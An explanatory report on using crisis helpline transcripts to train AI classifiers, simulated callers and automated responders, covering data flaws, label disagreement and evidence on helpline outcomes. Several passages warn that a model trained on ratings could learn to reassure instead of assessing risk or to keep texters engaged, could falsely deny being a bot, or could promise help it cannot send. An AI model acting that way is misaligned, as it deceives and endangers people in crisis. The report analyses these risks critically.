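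The researchers also translated every transcript into English and repeated the experiment. In the test set, 18 of 60 calls were high risk. The main model for each language performed as follows before and after fine-tuning.

| Transcripts and model | High-risk calls found, out of 18 | False alarms, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic, prompt only | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic, fine-tuned | 12 | 3 |
| English translation, prompt only | 11 | 6 |
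| English translation, fine-tuned | 16 | 6 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped with the Arabic transcripts. The test is too small to show that translating them works better, because each high-risk call changes the detection rate by more than five percentage points. Overall accuracy would have been a poor measure, since one small model was right 70% of the time by answering "no" for every call.

The models had more trouble with milder suicidal thoughts, and the fine-tuned versions caught only about three-quarters of at-risk calls. Ma and colleagues suggest that people talk about a plan directly, while a vague wish to be dead sounds much like general distress. Many transcripts probably also contain the operator's risk questions and the caller's replies. If so, the models were partly finding an assessment the operator had already made. Finding those assessments could help a supervisor check records,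 but it doesn't show that the models could judge the risk to a caller nobody has questioned yet.

A transcript also loses crying, hesitation and tone of voice. In *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs*, Chiba, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to restore them. They used 154 calls to a Chinese hotline, about 100 hours of audio, which two senior assessors had sorted into no crisis, low crisis, and medium-to-high crisis. They used one model to add notes from the audio to the transcript, such as "trembling voice" and "obvious sobbing", then trained a text model to predict the crisis level from the annotated version.

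Chiba and colleagues also trained that text model to write an explanation for each rating. The assessors hadn't written any, so the researchers had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, write them from the transcript, the correct level and the assessment rules. The training penalty was the sum of two parts, one for predicting the wrong level and one for failing to reproduce the explanation. Because gpt-oss-120b was given the correct level, its explanations are plausible justifications and don't record how an expert decided. The researchers used them only to aid training and evaluated the system solely against the experts' crisis levels.

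The system rated 80.5% of calls correctly. Its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for false alarms and misses and gives each crisis level equal weight, was 0.802. The gpt-oss-120b model scored 0.371 with a prompt alone. Much of the improvement came from cutting the calls into five-minute pieces, which created more than 900 training examples. Without this step, the score dropped to 0.702. Leaving out the notes on tone lowered the score to 0.761, and leaving out the explanations lowered it to 0.785. The full system's score varied by about 0.06 between test rounds, so the benefit of the explanations in particular is uncertain.

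Both studies trained models to match human ratings. *An Exploratory Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Subsequent Suicidal Acts* (2024) describes a Chinese hotline model that also aimed to predict what callers did later. Later behaviour is a better target for suicide prevention, but a helpline can use it only if someone finds out what happened to the callers.

### Summaries and searches without training

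Aselo, the contact centre software that Crisis Text Line acquired in 2026, uses general-purpose language models to reduce counsellors' paperwork. Tech Matters, the nonprofit that built Aselo, describes the work in *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry*. It included only helplines that opted in, removed identifying details from conversations before experimenting, and got OpenAI to agree not to retain any data.

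A counsellor can click once to get a three-paragraph summary of a chat and then edit it. In a test, working counsellors rated around 60% of the summaries and called 81% of those "very accurate". Slightly more chats ended with under 30 seconds of paperwork. Counsellors often left the summaries largely unchanged, which could mean the summaries were good or that busy counsellors weren't checking them closely.

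Choosing issue categories went less well. Tech Matters asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to pick the top three issues in a conversation, and in some tests included a few examples in the prompt. At two of three helplines, the model did better than choosing the three most common categories every time. But counsellors said they had trouble remembering how similar categories differed. Even a list of 163 categories didn't overwhelm them, they said, because they mostly used a familiar few. Tech Matters paused the AI experiments to work on the categories.

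Kids Help Phone has also tried prompting. In *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies*, Badawi, Aitken and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3 to describe each conversation in up to five short phrases. The helpline can run this model on its own computers. Experienced crisis responders judged that 81% of the phrases fitted. Some phrases described problems for which the helpline had no tag, such as forced marriage. When the researchers matched the phrases to FAIIR's 19 tags, the F1 score was 0.49, compared with 0.71 for FAIIR.

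The phrases were more useful for searching. Of 20 conversations that the new method picked out as about bullying, 14 were, compared with 5 of 20 from an analyst's keyword search. The reviewers seem to have checked only conversations that the methods had found, so the test doesn't show how many either method missed.

### Simulated callers

A developer can build a simulated caller by training a model on transcripts to predict the help-seeker's messages, using the counsellor's messages only as context. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes a chatbot by Demasi and colleagues, built before ChatGPT, that used annotated transcripts to imitate callers to a suicide hotline. Its replies were more varied and specific than those of simpler models. The paper also describes a game for child helpline counsellors in which trainees chose from fixed options, which avoided the difficulties of generating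 language. In Britain, Mental Health Innovations' *About Shout* lists a generative role-play simulator among the tools available to trainee volunteers.

Kids Help Phone and Toronto Metropolitan University are building a simulator with two main parts. One will play young people with anxiety or depression, and the other will assess the trainee's replies during the conversation. The assessor will apply the standards the helpline already uses to supervise volunteers, according to Wellcome's *Generative AI for Simulated Conversations*, the funder's summary of the 24-month project. The team plans to measure trainees' confidence, knowledge and skills, how many volunteers stay, and the effect on young people's anxiety and depression. It will also explore adapting the simulator for Childline Trinidad and Tobago.

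In March, Sodha and Shearkhani (2026) reported in *One Session, Infinite Support* that the team had finished a pilot phase of focus groups with clinicians, crisis responders and young volunteers. Sodha, a grade 12 student and co-applicant for the funding, advises on whether the simulated caller's language sounds dated or unnatural. Kids Help Phone didn't say when it announced the project whether it would fine-tune a model on its 750,000 transcripts or use them in some other way, such as looking up example conversations.

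A caller's reactions may be the hardest thing to imitate. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten collections of counselling dialogues, some real and others partly or wholly invented by language models. The invented conversations often ended plausibly, with the person less distressed, but the person's mood depended less on what the counsellor had just said than in the real ones. A trainee who practises with a simulated caller like that could reply badly, see the caller calm down anyway and conclude that the reply had worked. Better prompts made the timing of recovery more realistic but didn't make the reactions fully realistic.

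The real conversations in that comparison came from peer supporters, not a crisis line. An earlier study by the same group in *EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations about grief with Black texters. It too found that invented dialogues followed similar overall emotional trends but differed in the details. In the real conversations, distress persisted, and a message expressing a negative emotion usually led to another. Hope often appeared mid-conversation and didn't necessarily replace the grief.

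### Teaching a model to reply

Fine-tuning an automated responder reverses the roles, so that the model practises the counsellor's side. Call the conversation so far x and the tokens of the counsellor's next reply y₁, y₂ and so on. The training penalty, or loss, is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Given all the text up to a certain point, the model assigns a probability to the token the counsellor typed next. The lower that probability, the larger the penalty. The loss for the whole reply is the sum of these penalties.

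Suppose Leah writes "i can't do this any more" and the volunteer replies "Are you safe?" If each word is one token and the question mark is ignored, the model might initially give "Are" a probability of 0.2, "you" 0.9 and "safe" 0.05. The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the penalties are 1.61, 0.11 and 3.00, and the total loss is about 4.7. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss on this and many other replies. If the three probabilities later rise to 0.5, 0.95 and 0.4, the loss on this reply falls to about 1.7.

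This teaches the model to say what a counsellor would probably say, whether or not it helped. "Where are you right now?" might have been just as good a reply to Leah, but training gives it no credit because the volunteer didn't type it. Training also treats careless replies in the transcripts as correct answers, just as it does thoughtful ones.

In *Hanging in the Balance*, Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 on 10,000 Crisis Text Line conversations to generate counsellors' replies, using secure internal servers. On conversations held back from training, the model had a perplexity of 5.6, meaning its uncertainty about each token was on average about the same as in a choice among 5.6 equally likely tokens. The researchers used the model on old conversations and didn't let it talk to anyone. It generated ten possible replies at each point in a conversation,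 as part of a method for finding the moments when a counsellor's choice of words matters most.

Preference training can teach a model to favour better replies over merely likely ones. Suppose the fine-tuned model drafts two answers to Leah. Answer A is "Are you safe right now?" and answer B is "Everyone feels like that sometimes." A counsellor prefers A. One common method, direct preference optimisation, then uses the loss

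L = −log σ(β[Δ(A) − Δ(B)])

Δ(A) is the change in the log-probability of answer A since fine-tuning, and Δ(B) is the same for B. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. At first both changes are zero, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises A's log-probability by 2 and lowers B's by 3, the loss falls to 0.47. The model is now more likely to ask Leah about safety and less likely to dismiss her. After training on many such pairs, it may learn to respond the same way to new messages.

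Helpline archives aren't well suited to this method because they contain only the reply the counsellor sent, with no alternative to compare it to, and at most one rating for the whole conversation. A helpline could pay counsellors to compare drafts, or train a second model to predict ratings and use it to choose between drafts.

Nguyen and colleagues built a model similar to this second one for their own purpose. They trained it on 5,000 conversations, half of which texters had rated as helpful and half of which they had abandoned. It predicted which kind a conversation would be with 73% accuracy. The researchers looked for moments when this prediction varied widely across the ten possible replies. Real counsellors took about 102 seconds to answer at those moments, against 95 seconds when the choice of reply made little difference to the prediction. A helpline could use these predictions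 to alert a supervisor. Using them to train a responder would be riskier, because the responder might learn to keep people texting whether or not that made them safer. For example, a conversation would count as a failure if the texter stopped replying because her sister had arrived to look after her.

### What do transcripts add to a good prompt?

A helpline could instead put its clinical rules in a general model's prompt and use no transcripts. The prompt might tell the model to ask the same four risk questions a volunteer asks, and to bring in a human if the answers meet a set threshold. This avoids exposing old conversations, and staff can change a rule the same day without retraining the model. But it relies on the model following the rules in conversations that the rule writers didn't anticipate.

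Transcripts have helped classifiers. Fine-tuned models beat prompted ones in both the Lebanese and the Chinese studies, and FAIIR matched the helpline's tags better than Llama 3's phrases did. Part of what the fine-tuned models picked up was how each helpline applies its labels, which a general model wouldn't have learned. But the comparisons have weaknesses. The Llama 3 model was small, and it wrote its own phrases instead of choosing from the helpline's tags. In the Chinese study, the prompted model had to score three areas and add them up, while the fine-tuned one predicted the crisis level directly. None of these studies compared fine-tuning with prompting the strongest general models available in late 2026.

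The case for training a responder on transcripts is less developed. Real conversations show how people hint at danger, change the subject and react to a clumsy question, and the invented dialogues reproduced those reactions poorly. But Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their model could help find important moments, not whether it answered people better than a general model with good instructions. A helpline could also get some of the benefit without training on transcripts, by having experienced counsellors read past conversations and improve the rules.

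### Kids Help Phone's planned tool

When Kids Help Phone announced its partnership with the Vector Institute in 2023, it said that it "has and will always deliver service 'human to human'" and would use AI to assist its staff. It is now developing a generative AI tool that young people would use directly, with humans available as backup.

Kids Help Phone (2025) said in October that the tool would "appropriately assess risk levels", from a minor concern to suicidal ideation or action, and "initiate the right steps to keep the young person safe". It added, "A trained KHP clinical professional will always be available to respond, 24/7." It said the tool wasn't about AI replacing humans, and described it as both "actively in prototyping" and "still in early development".

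An undated issue of the magazine Interconnected describes two core uses for models trained on helpline transcripts. The first is a risk classifier, a language model trained to assess how much danger a young person may be in from their words and decide whether to escalate the conversation to a human. The second is a resource navigator that recommends local services. Both jobs are narrower than counselling, but the magazine calls them "only the starting point".

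In March 2026, Kids Help Phone's *Building What Comes Next* (2026) still described the tool as in development. It said the tool would guide young people towards coping strategies, reliable information, a counsellor or a trained responder.

These descriptions don't make clear whether a clinician reads each message, before or after the tool sends it, or is only available to respond. If no one reads each message, a young person's safety could depend on the classifier detecting the danger and alerting someone. It is also unclear what data the models are trained on. Kids Help Phone says that it uses its own data and refers to more than 50 million "aggregated and anonymized" data points from conversations. Aggregated data normally means totals, which couldn't teach a model to recognise how a particular teenager might say that she wants to die.

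## How good are the transcripts as training data?

Transcripts show how people in crisis write and how volunteers usually answer them, but they are much weaker evidence of which answers help. This limitation matters most for an automated responder, which learns by imitating the volunteers.

### Ratings in place of outcomes

A transcript ends when the texter stops texting, so a model can't learn from it whether a reply kept them safe. Developers have to use a proxy outcome instead, usually whether the texter said the conversation helped. But if a texter is considering an overdose, a volunteer who promises that everything will work out may leave them happier at the end of the chat than one who asks where the pills are. A model trained on those ratings could learn to reassure people when it should ask questions.

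Risk labels can also be proxies. In *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025) studied 3,309 chats with suicidal people on Sahar, an Israeli service. They labelled 312 as imminent risk because a volunteer and a supervisor had decided during the chat to involve the police or the online child protection bureau. A model trained on that label learns to predict when staff escalate. If staff tend to overlook people who describe a plan calmly, the model will tend to miss those people too.

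Satisfaction figures also leave out most texters. Piwek, who works for the charity that runs Shout, reports that 84% of texters who left written feedback in 2024 and 2025 found their conversation helpful. They left nearly 40,000 comments, while Shout handled about 1.2 million conversations in two years, so roughly 3% of conversations produced a comment. More people complete the survey than leave a comment, with a completion rate of 13.75% in *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale* and around 20% according to Ralton.

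If 200 of every 1,000 texters respond to the survey and 84% of them were helped, that is 168 people. The survey can't measure how many of the other 800 were helped. The share of all texters helped would be 17% if none of the 800 were, about 65% if 480 of them (60%) were, and 97% if all of them were. Piwek acknowledges that satisfied texters may be more likely to leave feedback.

A poor rating doesn't always mean poor counselling, either. Among the comments from people who rated their conversation unhelpful, 15% were positive or partly positive. Some texters thanked the volunteer for trying and said they needed a different kind of support. A model trained using these ratings to tell good replies from bad ones would classify those volunteers' messages as bad.

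### How often do counsellors ask about suicide?

For *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), Mishara and colleagues listened in on 2,611 calls to 14 centres in a US crisis network. The quality of help varied greatly between centres, and helpers did not systematically assess suicide risk.

*Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) gives detailed figures from this research for 1,431 callers. Helpers never asked 723 of them (51%) about suicide. Helpers knew that 159 callers were considering suicide and had settled on a method, but asked only 30 of these callers (19%) whether an attempt was already under way.

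Some of the people whom helpers didn't ask about suicide may have been calling about something else. But a separate study at eight hotlines suggests that helpers who don't ask can miss suicidal callers. Researchers followed up 801 callers whom the centres had classed as in crisis but not suicidal. Fifty-two said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, and 27 of them said they had told the helper so. A classifier trained on those records would learn from all 52 as examples of callers who weren't suicidal.

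These calls are about twenty years old, and the findings led the US Lifeline network to introduce risk assessment standards from January 2007. Practice seems to have remained uneven, though. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* reports that asking about suicide risk still varied considerably in 241 monitored calls at ten centres. *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers* describes a survey of counsellors at a telephone emergency service that didn't require them to ask about suicide risk. Of those surveyed, 26% said they never asked specific questions about it or asked only if the caller raised the subject. A fixed set of questions, like the four that Crisis Text Line uses, may make newer conversations more consistent, but a helpline should audit its own archive before training on it.

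A model that imitates counsellors also imitates their omissions. Suppose that counsellors ask a certain question in a share q of similar situations, and the model gives asking it a probability p. Treating this as a simple choice between asking and not asking, the average training penalty is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals q. A model that perfectly imitated the helpers in those 159 calls would ask whether an attempt was under way about 19% of the time. If its developers set it to always choose the likeliest reply, it would never ask. More transcripts of the same kind would only make it better at matching the 19%. The developers would have to add a rule, or write examples in which the counsellor does ask.

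The model would also learn from beginners. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes one study in which callers' suicide risk rose during 5.4% of calls with helpers who had more than 140 hours' experience and 12.2% of calls with less experienced ones. The reviewers thought the study had a high risk of bias, but the difference is plausible. The conversations used to build FAIIR, Kids Help Phone's tagging tool, involved 7,937 crisis responders, who handled an average of about 89 each, so people who were still learning probably wrote a fair share of the replies.

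### What do better conversations have in common?

Developers could try to train only on the best counselling if they could identify it. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) compared counsellors with high and low texter ratings, using about 81,000 text conversations. The better-rated counsellors adapted more to how a conversation was going. When a texter was vague, they checked what the person meant. They used fewer stock replies and identified the main problem sooner, which left more time to discuss what to do about it. In the more successful conversations, texters shifted towards talking about the future and other people.

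*Finding Your Voice* (Zhang, Filbin and colleagues, 2019) followed more than 3,400 counsellors as they gained experience. Each counsellor's language came to vary more from one conversation to the next and became easier to tell apart from that of other counsellors.

However, a model trained to imitate everyone's replies will tend to favour phrases that thousands of volunteers share, because they are easier to predict than one that a single experienced volunteer made up for Leah. Some of Shout's texters already dislike this in human volunteers. About 10% of the negative comments that Piwek analysed described the conversation as robotic or impersonal, and some texters wondered whether they were talking to a bot.

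These studies are useful for training volunteers, but they don't show that the better-rated habits cause better outcomes, because an easier conversation may allow a counsellor to behave differently. The invented figures below show how this could mislead a developer. They compare counsellors who start planning early with those who don't. In this example, planning early makes no difference to either group of texters.

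| Texters | Helped when the counsellor planned early | Helped when the counsellor didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Calmer | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| In severe distress | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All | 82 of 100 (82%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

Early planning appears to raise the success rate by 24 percentage points, but only because counsellors do it more often with calmer texters. A model that learned from this pattern might hurry a desperate person into making a plan. Researchers can adjust for how distressed each texter seemed, but the transcript may not fully show that distress.

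A better test is to change what counsellors do and see whether the results change. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* describes such a trial at 113, the Dutch suicide prevention service. The researchers trained counsellors in motivational interviewing, a method of drawing out a person's own reasons for change, and compared their chats with chats conducted as usual. The results were similar. The trial wasn't randomised and included only visitors who completed questionnaires before and after the chat, so it could have missed a real benefit. Still, a promising technique may not improve outcomes when counsellors adopt it deliberately.

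### Labels that experts dispute

A classifier needs correct labels more than it needs good counselling, but experts often disagree about which labels are correct. At Kids Help Phone, one volunteer tags each conversation and usually nobody reviews the tags. When Obadinma and colleagues had experienced responders tag 40 difficult conversations, the original tags had an average F1 score of only 0.47 against theirs, where 1 is a perfect match. Some tags are also vague. For example, "isolated" could apply to many conversations.

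Risk is hard to label, even for specialists. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, had four trained psychologists assess 100 young people from their chats with the German helpline krisenchat. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the psychologists' agreement was 0.91 on whether someone was at low risk but 0.63 on high risk. They agreed perfectly on whether a person heard voices, but much less on hopelessness (0.62). All 100 were girls or women, so agreement might differ for other users.

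On Sahar, Levi-Belz and colleagues compared volunteers' labels with those of clinical psychologists who read 600 chats afterwards. They used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The volunteers had put 200 chats in each of three categories, which makes pₑ one third. The reported κ of 0.731 therefore means that the two groups agreed on about 82% of chats. That is good for a judgement made in the middle of a crisis, but it still leaves nearly one chat in five in dispute.

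The psychologists may not always have been right. Someone who reads a transcript later has more time but may know less than the counsellor did. In *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, reviewers reread 32 conversations that SafeUT's counsellors had rated as higher risk and a model had rated as lower risk, and agreed with the model on 15. But the counsellors could see a person's earlier contacts with the service, and may have based some ratings on information that wasn't in the transcript. A model can't learn to make those ratings from the text alone.

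Random mistakes partly cancel out when there are many examples, although they make a model's test scores hard to interpret. If 18% of the labels were wrong, a perfect model would appear 82% accurate. Consistent mistakes are worse because the model learns them. If volunteers underestimate the risk to texters who make jokes, the model will learn that joking is a sign of safety. Ma and colleagues warn that their Lebanese model can at best reproduce the operators' judgement, including its errors. Operators had also recorded answers to all five questions about suicidal thoughts for only 280 of the 438 calls that had any answers.

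### Damaged and unfinished conversations

The software that removed identifying details from Kids Help Phone's transcripts damaged some of them. Obadinma and colleagues report that it often deleted whole phrases and sentences, along with harmless words such as "turkey". On Sahar, "I am on my way to the bridge now" was typical of chats with people at imminent risk. If such software mistook "bridge" for an identifying place name, it would delete the most urgent word in the message.

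Phone calls have a further problem, because software has to turn the speech into text. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of words replaced, dropped and wrongly added, and N is the number of words spoken. Ma and colleagues didn't measure this rate. They point out that dialect, crying, broken speech and people talking over each other all make crisis calls hard to transcribe, and that checking a small sample by hand would show how bad the problem is. In a call of about 730 words, the typical length in their study, an error rate of 10% would mean around 73 mistakes. Most might be harmless, but losing "not" from "I'm not safe" reverses the meaning.

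Even a perfect transcript leaves out the caller's voice. *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers* cites research that suicidal people's speech becomes hollow and toneless. An operator might worry on hearing a caller say "I'm fine" in that voice, but the words alone would give a model no sign of risk.

Many conversations also stop without a proper ending. SafeUT's reviewers examined 65 conversations on which the model and the counsellor had disagreed, and found that the person had stopped replying in 25 of them. Helplines also sometimes end conversations too soon. About 12% of the negative comments at Shout were about time limits, or about stepping away from the phone for a moment and returning to find the conversation closed. A responder trained on those conversations could learn to end them while people still need help.

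Helpline transcripts also include hoaxes and abuse. *Experiences and wellbeing of Samaritans crisis line volunteers in Ireland* lists abusive calls among the main things that upset volunteers. Tagged pranks are rare at Kids Help Phone, but filtering pranks out automatically would be risky. At its chosen threshold, FAIIR found 66% of the tagged pranks, but only 34% of the conversations it flagged as pranks had that tag. Deleting everything it flagged would remove about two conversations not tagged as pranks for every one that was. Some of the conversations without the tag might be from teenagers whose real problems sounded unlikely.

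### Whose conversations are missing?

An archive includes only people who found the helpline and were able to use it. Among the 17% of Kids Help Phone's texters who answered its demographic survey, 75% identified as female and 77.5% as being of European ancestry, but these figures may not describe the other texters. At Shout, 6.2% of survey respondents said they had an autism diagnosis, while *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale* used a model to estimate the share across all conversations at 1.3%. That estimate is also uncertain, because the model was trained on survey respondents and could miss anyone who never mentioned autism.

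Small samples make it hard to check whether a model treats demographic groups equally. FAIIR's scores were similar across 27 groups, which Obadinma and colleagues take as evidence that it is unbiased. But the test included only 10 conversations with First Nations respondents and 17 with deaf respondents, so one or two badly tagged conversations could noticeably change either group's result.

Language, country and age also limit what the data covers. Sahar answers people in Hebrew and Arabic, but Ma and colleagues note that an earlier published analysis of its chats covered only the Hebrew ones. A responder trained on American transcripts might direct somebody in Dublin to 911. One trained mostly on transcripts from teenagers has few examples from people like a 75-year-old widower, who may describe wanting to die in quite different words.

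Young people's language also changes quickly. By late 2026, even the newest conversations used to train FAIIR are more than three years old. Its silent trial covered only the seven months after those conversations, which is too short to show how accurate the model would be after several years of new slang. To find out, the helpline has to keep testing it on recent conversations, which means using messages from more texters.

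### What a model can't copy

Some of a counsellor's messages depend on actions the counsellor can take. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) reports that helpers sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration on 24.6% of calls about imminent risk. A model trained on such conversations could learn to write "I'm sending help now" without being able to send anyone. Its developers would have to connect those words to an emergency procedure and stop the model from using them when the procedure fails.

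The decision behind a message is also often missing from the transcript. On Sahar, the volunteer consults an on-call supervisor before involving the police. If the transcript contains only the volunteer's resulting message to the texter, a model can learn how the decision was worded but not why it was made. A responder also needs someone to hand the conversation to and clear rules for when to do so, and a model can't get either by imitating transcripts.

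Training on transcripts may also teach a model to falsely deny being a bot, because volunteers can truthfully say no when texters ask whether they are one. Developers can delete or rewrite such exchanges, but many ordinary phrases, such as "I'm sitting here with you" or "I've felt like that too", also imply a human presence.

For some people, that human presence may be much of what helps. Of the Shout texters who rated their conversation as helpful and left a comment, 37% wrote a short note thanking the volunteer for their help and for giving up their time. A model can produce the same sentences without anyone giving up their time, so high ratings for a volunteer's words don't show that people would value those words as much from a model.

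### Repairs, and what they require from texters

The most direct way to improve the labels is to have experts rate the transcripts again, but this is slow. In the krisenchat study, four psychologists each judged 100 chat histories on 16 risk factors, a total of 6,400 judgements. In the group at highest risk, a typical history contained more than 600 messages. Work on this scale is realistic for a good test set, but not for an archive of 700,000 conversations. Re-rating also requires more people to read what texters wrote in confidence. Thomas and colleagues limited this exposure by using raters who already worked in krisenchat's suicide prevention unit, but relied on the terms of service for consent.

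Filtering is cheaper and doesn't require anyone to contact texters, but it can easily remove the wrong conversations. *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale* left out 85,803 of Shout's 271,445 conversations because they were very short or very long. The texter had probably not engaged in the short ones, but the long ones were typically emergencies, so a model trained only on the rest would have seen few emergencies. Keeping only conversations that texters rated highly would exclude people who don't answer surveys, much as an opt-in does.

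Filtering by what the counsellor did would be safer, for example by checking whether they asked about a plan after the texter mentioned dying. Conversations that fail the check are still useful for testing a classifier or building a realistic simulated caller. Filtering doesn't solve the consent problem, though, because the model still learns from the words of everyone whose conversation passes.

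Only follow-up can supply the missing outcomes, and it requires the most from texters. For *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), researchers assessed 1,085 suicidal callers during their calls and interviewed 380 of them (35%) again within three weeks. Joiner and colleagues report that 44 of these callers said the call had stopped them from killing or harming themselves. Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal adults about two weeks after they called the US Lifeline in 2020 or 2021, according to Psychiatric News (2025). Follow-up misses people who don't want to talk again and anyone who has died.

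Hospital and death records would include some of those people, but researchers can use the records only if the helpline knows who they are. The Lebanese helpline is anonymous, so researchers can't link its calls to national records. To link Leah's transcript to her records, a helpline would have to keep her identity attached to it, which de-identification is meant to prevent. Her outcome weeks later would also depend on her family, her treatment and much else, so researchers couldn't tell from it which of the volunteer's messages had helped.

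A helpline could reasonably ask a limited number of texters for explicit permission to link their chats to records of what happened to them afterwards, and store the linked records separately from any training data. It could then check whether people who say they feel better at the end of a chat are safer a month later. If they aren't, developers shouldn't train a model to earn good ratings.

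## Do automated crisis responders help people?

Nobody has published a trial in which a model trained on helpline transcripts replied to people in crisis, so there is no direct evidence that such a model would help or harm them. The closest evidence comes from studies of human helplines, software that directs people to those helplines, and therapy chatbots, which researchers have mostly tested on people who weren't in immediate danger.

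### What human helplines achieve

Suicidal people who call a helpline usually say afterwards that it helped. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports two-week follow-up interviews with 437 suicidal callers to the US line. Of these callers, 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. About half had attempted suicide before, and 42% had wanted to die more than they wanted to live. By the time of the interview, 41% had had suicidal thoughts again.

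The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how these callers would have fared without the call. It also left out anyone who needed emergency services. Of the callers whom counsellors invited, 77% agreed to be contacted. The researchers then selected eligible callers, and 71% of those selected completed an interview.

Ratings from before and after a conversation have a related weakness, because people tend to contact a helpline when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better an hour later anyway. Suppose Leah's distress is usually about 5 out of 10 but reaches 9 on the night she texts. If it is 6 when the conversation ends, the volunteer may have calmed her, or the worst may have passed by itself, and the ratings can't show which.

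*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* reviewed 33 studies published up to 2018 and rated 80% of them at high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials, and neither compared people who reached a helpline with people who didn't. The better trial tested a training course for counsellors, using 1,507 monitored calls to centres that introduced the course at different times. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end of the call were 1.74 times as high when the counsellor had taken the course. This is good evidence that a counsellor's skill matters, but it doesn't show how much better a call is than no call.

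Researchers can't ethically turn suicidal callers away to create a comparison group, and comparing callers with everyone else can be badly misleading. In a Hong Kong study, older men who had used a helpline died by suicide at a rate of 86.3 per 100,000, compared with 32.6 among older men generally. The helpline is very unlikely to have caused the difference, because people already at higher risk were more likely to use it.

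Text services have weaker evidence than phone lines. Gould and colleagues' earlier survey research found that nearly 90% of Crisis Text Line's respondents thought the conversation had helped, and nearly half of the suicidal respondents felt less suicidal afterwards. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review from September 2026, found that phone and text counselling consistently reduced distress or suicidal thoughts, though most of the evidence was on short-term effects. Results were more mixed for a moderated online forum where suicidal people could write about their distress. Of the users surveyed, 35% felt better, 53% felt no different and 12% felt worse.

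Human helpers also make terrible mistakes. In four of the 1,431 monitored US calls described earlier, the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. So it would be unreasonable to require an automated responder to be perfect, but a fair comparison has to count serious failures as well as average ratings.

### Has 988 reduced suicides?

The best evidence that helplines may save lives comes from the launch of 988 in July 2022. Patel, Liu and Jena used suicide deaths from 1999 onwards to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by the end of 2024 without the launch. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 deaths, which is 4,372 (11%) fewer than the projected 39,901.

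The researchers checked other explanations. Suicides among young people in England, which had no similar launch, didn't fall in the same way. US cancer deaths, which a helpline shouldn't affect, didn't change significantly. In the ten states where answered calls rose most, youth suicides were 18.2% below the projection, compared with 10.6% in the ten states where they rose least.

The comparison between states partly supports the helpline explanation. Calls rose by 146% in the first group and only 24% in the second, yet the fall in deaths in the second group was still more than half as large as in the first, so something else probably contributed in both. States that answered many more calls may also have expanded other mental health services.

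Later figures are less encouraging. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports nearly 250 more suicides across all ages in 2025 than in 2024, while contacts to 988 continued to rise. Firearm suicides reached their highest level. The earlier result concerned younger people, so these figures don't disprove it, but they show that many things besides a helpline affect the national total.

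Even if 988 does save lives, that wouldn't by itself show that a chatbot would, because the 988 expansion paid for trained people who could talk to callers, find local services and send an ambulance.

### Software that sends people to a human

The best-tested use of automation in a crisis is persuading people to contact a human service. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested this on Koko, the peer support platform that later tried AI-drafted replies. They randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. Software then identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators reviewing uncertain cases.

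Both groups saw a list of crisis services. The control group then carried on as usual. The app asked the other group how likely they were to use the services, and 21.8% said "very likely". Those who said they weren't likely to use them could choose from a menu of common worries and read a short reply to each. For example, someone afraid that a helpline would send the police learned that this happens in under 1% of cases.

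A few hours later, the app asked people whether they had tried any of the services. Reported use was 23% higher in the group that got the extra help. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the control group reported using a service, about 49% of the other group would have.

Only 652 people, or 41.3%, answered the follow-up. Response rates were similar in the two groups (42% and 41%), which makes the comparison more believable. But people at high risk were slightly less likely to answer, and nobody checked whether respondents had really contacted a service. The study didn't measure whether those who did were safer. Morris was a co-founder of Koko, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

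Despite these limits, the results are promising for narrow automation like this software, which used fixed replies, dealt with one problem and was meant to connect the person with a human. The evidence doesn't support letting a model conduct the whole conversation.

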